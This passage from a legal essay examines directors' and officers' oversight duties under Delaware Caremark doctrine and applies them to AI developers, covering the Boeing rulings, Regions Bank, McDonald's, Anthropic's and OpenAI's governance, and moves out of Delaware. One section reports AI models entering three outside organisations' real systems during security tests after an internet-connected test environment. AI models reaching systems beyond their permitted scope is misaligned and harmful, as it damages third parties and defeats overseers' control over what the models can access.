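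The plaintiffs also argued that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely. Zurn treated the targets as business decisions because the plaintiffs did not allege that the targets broke any law, and Boeing had postponed production increases when problems arose. A federal court in Virginia had allowed related securities claims to proceed, but those concerned what Boeing told investors about its safety oversight. An AI company that exaggerates its safety work could face a securities suit even if its directors have met their duty of oversight.

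### Regions Bank and the dispute over the new ruling

A board that investigates a warning can still lose a motion to dismiss. Regions Bank charged overdraft fees on some purchases even though the customers had enough money when they made them. In November 2019 its directors received a draft complaint from the bank's former deputy general counsel, who said the practice was illegal and the bank had fired him for objecting to it. The bank hired a law firm, which reported back in December, but the bank kept charging the fees until July 2021. The federal consumer finance regulator concluded that Regions had delayed ending them while it looked for other fees to replace the revenue it would lose. The bank paid $191 million in penalties and refunds.

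In *Brewer v. Turner*, McCormick (2025) let the claim proceed because the directors might have deliberately continued an illegal practice to protect revenue. A later order published by the Delaware Courts quotes the regulator's finding that the bank's compliance staff had considered it less risky to end the fees first. Reynolds (2025) reported that McCormick refused to send the case for an early appeal. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to hear one that December, according to Casemine's *Rule 42's "Exceptional Circumstances" Barrier*.

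Lawyers disagree about whether the 2026 Boeing ruling retreats from *Regions Bank*. Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, think it takes a narrower view of red flags. They point out that McCormick accepted a fired employee's accusations as a warning and was willing to combine several weaker warnings. Wachtell Lipton (2026) thinks the Boeing ruling reaffirms existing law. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) likewise stresses how much Boeing's oversight had improved between the two suits.

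The second reading is more persuasive. Zurn relied on established precedents, and even Yim and colleagues accept that Boeing's managers were trying to fix their problems, whereas Regions allegedly knew how to stop breaking the law but delayed doing so. But she was generous to the directors about the false certifications, which had continued at a steady rate for three years with the board's knowledge. Another judge might have let that part of the case proceed.

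The FAA letters were also more closely related to the accident than Yim and colleagues suggest when they describe them as being about the removal of data from public registries. The letters concerned records of parts removed from airplanes, the same kind of record that the workers failed to make when they took out the bolts.

### What carries over to AI

MCAS is a useful comparison because it was safety-critical software that could override a pilot who had never heard of it. Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus and wanted to avoid costly pilot training. AI developers are also under pressure to release products before their rivals do, and a safety researcher's objection can stop at a middle manager, as the Boeing engineers' objections did. Zurn criticized the board in the first Boeing case for relying on whatever Muilenburg chose to tell it. An AI company's directors can avoid that mistake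 by requiring reports of test results and staff objections at fixed intervals, whether or not the chief executive considers them important.

The comparison is weaker on regulation. The FAA certifies airliners before they carry passengers, enforces detailed manufacturing rules and can ground a fleet. A plaintiff suing an aircraft maker can therefore often name a rule the company broke. No American regulator certifies AI models in this way, so a plaintiff suing an AI developer has fewer rules to cite. Without certification, AI directors also cannot argue that a regulator approved the product, but that argument did not save Boeing's board.

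Aviation also has a long record of how planes fail. Engineers knew that the sensor was unreliable and that a critical system should not depend on a single part. AI developers are still discovering how their models fail, so early warnings are likely to be ambiguous, and a new kind of accident may not resemble anything the board has heard about. Both make a red-flag claim harder to win.

### A worked example: AI models that escaped their tests

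On July 30, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the real systems of three organizations during security tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test runs after OpenAI reported a similar problem. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards against hacking, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, Anthropic described a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

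If such an incident cost the company a large sum and a stockholder sued its directors, the stockholder's case would depend on the board's minutes and papers.

To show that the board had no reporting system, the plaintiff would look for a long period in which the board did not regularly discuss model testing or security and had no committee responsible for them. California's rule on quarterly safety reports to directors would make such a gap especially damaging.

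A red-flag claim requires a warning that the directors saw. Anthropic found the January incident only in August, so the board could not have taken it as a warning about the other three. The plaintiff would need an earlier document, such as a memo telling directors that a partner's test network might be connected to the internet. A memo that went only to the security team would support a reporting-system claim but not a red-flag claim.

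**A clear need to act.** A slide that rated test security as a moderate risk and listed planned improvements would closely resemble the reports in the second Boeing case. The directors would be in a far worse position if the minutes recorded that a model had already reached an outside company's systems and that the tests were continuing unchanged.

A report that models had ignored the limits of an earlier test would probably be similar enough to the harm, even if a different partner had run that test. Reports about false answers or customers' misuse of a chatbot would not be.

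**More than business risk.** How much to spend on isolating a test network is normally a business decision. American law prohibits intentional unauthorized access to computers, but it is unclear whether a developer breaks that law when a configuration error lets its model into a system. The plaintiff would have a stronger case if the minutes showed that lawyers had told the board the tests were illegal.

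Anthropic's public response would help its directors against a claim of conscious disregard. It searched its records and disclosed what it found, and eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that the company added real-time monitoring and stronger isolation for tests. To make the case resemble *Regions Bank*, the plaintiff would need to show something like a decision to avoid delaying a product launch by continuing tests that the board knew were unlawful.

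A later incident would put the directors at greater legal risk because they could not plausibly claim to have missed the July disclosure, just as Boeing's board could not have missed the first crash. If a model broke into another company's systems a year later and the minutes showed that no director had asked whether the promised fixes were working, the plaintiff would have a much stronger red-flag claim.

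### Board practice and the paperwork problem

Most companies that use AI lack the governance structures and knowledgeable directors needed to oversee it, according to lawyers at Alston & Bird in Law360's *How Boards Can Shrink The AI Governance Gap*. Investors may also find it hard to tell which boards are paying attention. *AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026) notes that an advisory committee to the Securities and Exchange Commission has recommended requiring companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI, and that leading institutional investors want more openness about its use.

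Bafus and colleagues advise companies to keep a list of all their AI systems, make someone responsible for each and give employees a way to challenge the systems' decisions. They also advise the board to decide whether to oversee AI itself or assign that to a committee, and how often to discuss it. To support this advice, they cite a 2021 ruling about a data breach at Marriott, in which the judge said that corporate governance must evolve as cybersecurity risks become clearer. However, the stockholders lost that case, and the judge rejected their argument that reports of weaknesses in the company's security were red flags.

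Other advice concerns the written record. Debevoise observes that it helped Boeing to have recorded each risk along with its cause, the person responsible and the response. Bafus and colleagues warn boards about using AI to take notes, because the software may attribute a remark to the wrong director and the company may have to hand over the transcript in a lawsuit. Yim and colleagues put more weight on what directors do with a report, and recommend ending illegal practices reasonably promptly, particularly where lives are at risk.

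Because the doctrine focuses on records, it is open to the criticism that it rewards paperwork over safety. The second Boeing case partly supports this criticism. The directors received reports for years, yet the false certifications continued and a plane left the factory missing four bolts. The FAA's letters did not count as red flags, partly because the board's reports did not describe their contents, which gives managers a reason to keep such reports vague. An AI company could likewise show its directors a slide on "model risk" every quarter without ever showing them a failed test.

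The main reply is that regular reporting makes it harder for directors to claim ignorance. *Regions Bank* supports this, because the board's minutes and the complaint it had received were central to the case against the board. Reporting also gives conscientious directors a chance to act before anyone is hurt, whereas a lawsuit usually comes afterward. But the reply is convincing only if the reports are specific. Directors who read that a model escaped a test, and that the cause has not been fixed, have to act or leave a record of not acting. Directors who see only a slide rating the risk as moderate are under much less pressure.

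## AI labs: officers, public benefit corporations and moves out of Delaware

Executives at an AI company usually learn of a dangerous test result before the directors do. A stockholder who cannot show what the board knew may therefore want to sue the executives, and a 2023 ruling confirmed that Delaware law allows such suits. American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes about directors' and officers' duties, so Delaware law governs those duties at Anthropic and OpenAI, which are incorporated there but based in San Francisco.

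### Executives' duty of oversight

David Fairhurst ran human resources at McDonald's from 2015 to 2019. According to a stockholder complaint, he and the chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, promoted heavy drinking at headquarters, his department ignored complaints of sexual harassment, and employees feared retaliation if they spoke up. More than a dozen restaurant workers filed harassment complaints with a federal agency in 2016, and workers in ten cities held a one-day strike over the issue in 2018. Employees also accused Fairhurst of harassment. The board disciplined him for one incident and dismissed him in November 2019.

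In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers owe a duty of oversight, rejecting the argument by Fairhurst, McDonald's former head of human resources, that only directors do. Chancellor Allen had based the duty in *Caremark* on the board's need for information, and Laster pointed out that directors get most of their information from officers. An officer must therefore try in good faith to gather information about his own area and report red flags upward. A chief executive is responsible for the whole company, while a head of human resources is responsible mainly for that department but might have to speak up about a glaring danger in another. Officers, like directors, are liable only if they acted in bad faith. Laster inferred bad faith from allegations that Fairhurst ignored harassment he was responsible for preventing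 and committed harassment himself.

About five weeks later, however, Laster dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the complaints by hiring consultants, revising the company's policies and introducing new training. They therefore faced no serious threat of liability and could decide for themselves whether McDonald's should sue Fairhurst, so the claim against him failed as well. An officer may thus escape a derivative suit because the directors met their own oversight duties.

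The board itself can still sue an officer. McDonald's sued Easterbrook, its former chief executive, after finding that he had hidden sexual relationships with employees, and in 2021 he returned pay worth about $105 million. If the company goes bankrupt, its claims usually pass to a representative of its creditors, who does not have to show demand futility as a shareholder would. In *Teligent* (2025), which followed the collapse of a generic drug maker, oversight claims against former directors and officers largely survived a motion to dismiss. If an accident bankrupted an AI developer, the people it injured might be among the creditors who shared in any recovery, unlike in an ordinary derivative suit.

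Since 2022, Delaware has let companies extend exculpation to certain senior officers, but only for claims that stockholders bring directly, such as a class action over a merger. The statute excludes claims by the company and derivative claims, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf, so the board can still hold managers to account. Every Caremark claim is derivative, so exculpation does not protect officers against one. A stockholder who cannot prove that an officer acted in bad faith can also still bring a derivative claim alleging gross negligence, a claim that the usual exculpation clause would defeat if it were brought against directors.

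### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both identify the executives who judge whether a model is safe. Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal advisory group assesses the risks, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether risk assessments and the resulting plans are adequate. The board and an independent trust must also approve the risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models already posing similar dangers (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*).

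These policies would make it hard for the named executives to claim that a dangerous release was someone else's responsibility. Suppose a test shows that a model can help design a biological weapon, and the head of safety hides the result to protect a launch date. A plaintiff could sue the head of safety on the kind of claim that Laster recognized against Fairhurst. If the head of safety reports the result to the chief executive, who suppresses it, the chief executive is the more obvious defendant. If they both examine the result and wrongly conclude that the safeguards are adequate, they have probably made a good-faith mistake.

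Sharma proposes that companies specify who can pause a release and who can override the pause, and that they record the reasons for any override beforehand. He would also have the finance chief calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Such records would help a cautious executive show that she had raised the alarm and would show a court who had overruled her.

### Anthropic's board and stockholders

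Anthropic became a public company on November 19, 2026. The cover of its *Form S-1* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, describes "a novel capital and corporate governance structure". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against other interests. Its charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

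The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. It has five members with no financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. A special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) worked out from the earlier charter that, before the offering, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant and the chief executive could break a tied board vote.

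The board has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* If the committee meets and receives real information, a plaintiff would struggle to allege that the board had no reporting system at all.

Ordinary stockholders cannot vote out this board, which makes their right to sue more important. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that directors are difficult to replace. A holder of a single share can bring a Caremark claim on the company's behalf, but generally only if she owned stock when the alleged wrong happened. Employees and venture investors who already held stock could therefore sue over the test escapes that Anthropic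 disclosed in July, but people who first bought shares in the November offering normally could not.

Suing to enforce the trust's own terms is much harder. Sharma found that to sue, outside stockholders need at least 10 percent of the eligible voting power, held continuously for a year and throughout the lawsuit. The company, the trustees and the founders' entity have separate rights to enforce the terms, but an outside investor cannot force them to.

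### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and turned its commercial business into a Delaware public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26 percent stake. Microsoft, other investors and employees held most of the rest. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company.

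The memorandum also gives a safety and security committee the power to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI promised that the commercial company's directors would consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. Those directors would therefore have trouble arguing that skipping a safety test was a reasonable sacrifice for profit.

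The committee belongs to the foundation, however, not the company in which investors own stock. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Investors can bring a derivative suit against the commercial company's directors, but a nonprofit has no stockholders, so usually only its directors or the state attorney general can enforce its directors' duties. A warning that reached Kolter would count against the commercial directors only if he passed it on or they learned of it another way, such as by also serving on the foundation's board. The attorneys general could act without waiting for a financial loss, so they may matter more than investors in enforcing OpenAI's safety promises.

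### The balancing duty

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation statute requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company and the public benefit named in its charter. The statute does not assign weights to these interests. A director meets the duty by making an informed and disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think Anthropic's arrangements leave it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

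The people affected cannot sue to enforce the balance, because section 365 gives directors no duty to them. Stockholders can sue only if together they own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 percent. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected for Anthropic, 2 percent would be worth $30 billion, so going public made such a suit far more practical for its investors.

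A director who fails to balance the interests is unlikely to pay damages. Unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, the statute does not treat the failure as bad faith or disloyalty for purposes of exculpation and indemnification. The legislature wanted to let directors make difficult trade-offs without risking their own money. Poor balancing is therefore closer to carelessness than to the conscious disregard of duty that *Stone* requires.

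Directors of a public benefit corporation still owe the full oversight duty. The ordinary rules of Delaware law apply except where the statute changes them, and nothing in section 365 permits directors to ignore a danger they know they must monitor. Defendants would probably try to present a Caremark claim as a complaint about how the directors balanced competing interests. That argument would be strong if the minutes recorded a debate about releasing a model despite some risk, because the directors would have made a decision. It would be weak if the board had never asked about the risk, since there would be no decision to defend.

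A safety mission makes one part of the plaintiff's case easier, because directors could hardly call AI safety peripheral when the charter names responsible development as the company's purpose and the securities filing warns of "existential risks to humanity". The mission is also some evidence that directors knew safety needed their attention. But it does not prove that they consciously ignored it, create a financial loss to recover, or turn a voluntary standard into positive law. OpenAI's undertakings to the attorneys general are more binding than an ordinary mission statement, but it is untested whether a Delaware court would treat breaking them as illegal conduct.

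### Will the structures protect safety?

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fan and Nguyen (2025) report in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

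*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, treats the episode as a sign that OpenAI had already moved away from its mission. It predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will both drift toward maximizing profit. Their founders weakened the power of ordinary stockholders but gave equity to employees and technology companies whose labor and computing power the founders could not replace. The chapter argues that these groups, which it calls "superstakeholders," can push a company toward profit without winning a board election.

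This is a problem for private enforcement too, because stockholders may welcome a risky launch. According to the chapter, investors are unlikely to sue trustees who permit unsafe but profitable strategies. That is persuasive before an accident, but less so afterward, when investors have lost money and can sue under the oversight duty to recover it. The chapter also predates OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the attorneys general, who hold no equity and can intervene while a risky strategy is still profitable.

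Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) warns about people who can override investors for the sake of a mission, whom it calls "self-appointed mission guardians". Its main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with power over the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The decision led to boycotts, divestment and lawsuits that hurt investors, and Unilever then gave the licensee the permanent right to make the sales the board had wanted to stop.

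Fried and Reiter see the same "double trouble" at OpenAI, where the attempt to remove Altman nearly destroyed the company and ended with safety-minded researchers leaving to start potential competitors. They think Anthropic has reduced this risk with a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of stockholders remove the trust's power, though they accept that this makes the trust less able to protect the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the later filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together.

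Two companies are very little evidence for a general rule, as Fried and Reiter partly acknowledge. The OpenAI case is also ambiguous because an independent review found that the board acted over a breakdown in trust, not over AI safety. That finding weakens both Fried and Reiter's account of guardians overreaching in pursuit of a mission and the claim that profit defeated a safety decision. Their warning is still relevant to directors' liability, because a lab's directors could meet their oversight duty by receiving good reports and then respond so badly that they made the company less safe.

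To rely less on each founder's design, Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require a board-level AI safety committee at AI startups. If Delaware adopted the rule, a lab without a committee would be breaking the law, which would greatly strengthen a claim that its directors failed to set up a reporting system. But a committee may achieve little. In the second Boeing case, the company's committee met regularly and did not prevent the door-plug blowout. A committee that met often but learned little could do more to protect directors from liability than to protect the public. A company that disliked the rule could also try to reincorporate outside Delaware.

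### Delaware's 2025 amendments

Delaware amended its corporation statute in March 2025 through SB 21, partly to discourage companies from leaving. The law made it easier for companies to protect deals with controlling stockholders from legal challenge. It also narrowed stockholders' right to inspect books and records. A stockholder can now generally obtain the charter, bylaws, board and committee minutes, papers given to the board for its decisions and a few similar records, but not directors' emails. She must describe her purpose and the records she wants with reasonable particularity. To get anything more, she generally has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary. If the company has no board minutes, a judge can order it to produce a functional equivalent.

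These limits hinder reporting-system claims less, because minutes that never mention AI safety are evidence for the claim. They hinder red-flag claims more, because the crucial warning may be in an email. The first Boeing complaint drew on directors' emails, which a stockholder today would struggle to obtain before suing. The limits hinder claims against officers most, because board minutes seldom record what a head of safety knew, particularly if she allegedly kept it from the board. SB 53's quarterly reports to directors could partly fill this gap at large AI developers.

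In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld SB 21's protections for controlling stockholders' deals and their retroactive effect. The case did not concern the law's new limits on stockholders' access to company records.

### Nevada, Texas and the option to leave

Nevada protects directors and officers from liability by default, without an exculpation clause. A plaintiff must show a breach of duty that involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. The Nevada Supreme Court held in 2020 that the defendant must have known the conduct was wrongful. A board that knowingly let its company break the law could still be liable. A claim against directors who never set up reporting on a lawful but dangerous activity would be harder to win, because the stockholder would have to show that their inaction was intentional misconduct.

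Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies incorporated there require stockholders to own a minimum stake, set as high as 3 percent of the shares, before bringing a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, that could mean a stake of $30 billion. Tesla adopted the 3 percent threshold almost immediately. Few pension funds own that much of a large company, so the rule can block even a well-supported claim unless several big investors sue together. Texas law also presumes that directors of listed companies acted properly unless the plaintiff shows fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers.

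| Company | State of incorporation | What this means for an oversight suit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware | *Caremark* applies; public benefit corporation |
| OpenAI's commercial company | Delaware | *Caremark* applies; public benefit corporation under a foundation's control |
| Alphabet | Delaware | *Caremark* applies |
| Meta | Delaware | *Caremark* applies |
| Microsoft | Washington | Washington law applies, though its courts often look to Delaware |
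| SpaceX, including its AI division | Texas | Texas law applies, including the option of an ownership threshold |

SpaceX moved its incorporation out of Delaware in 2024, soon after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla. The Delaware Supreme Court later reversed that ruling. In 2026, SpaceX acquired Musk's AI company, xAI, which had started as a Nevada benefit corporation but dropped that status in 2024. An AI company can therefore give up its commitment to public benefit without any finding that it broke its promises.

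Delaware law does little to stop a company from reincorporating elsewhere. In a 2025 case about Tripadvisor's planned move to Nevada, the Delaware Supreme Court applied its most deferential standard because the directors were not trying to avoid any existing or threatened lawsuit. A move does not erase liability for earlier conduct, so a board cannot reincorporate after an AI disaster to have that conduct judged under more lenient law.

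Anthropic and OpenAI would also find it harder to leave Delaware than a company controlled by one founder, such as Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes. Anthropic's founders have enough votes to win a general stockholder ballot, but the board would first have to approve the move, and the trust elects most of the directors. OpenAI's foundation can replace any director who supports a move it opposes.

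Oversight claims give companies little reason to leave Delaware, since directors usually win them there. The disputes that drove recent departures mostly concerned controlling stockholders and executive pay. The threat of further departures probably weakens the oversight duty mainly by influencing Delaware's legislature. The legislature narrowed stockholders' access to corporate records in 2025, and before requiring AI safety committees it would have to consider whether doing so would drive companies to Texas or Nevada. State safety laws are harder to avoid by reincorporating. California's SB 53 applies to a large developer whether it is a Delaware or a Texas corporation, although Texas law could leave a Texas corporation's stockholders with no practical way to sue directors for ignoring the statute.
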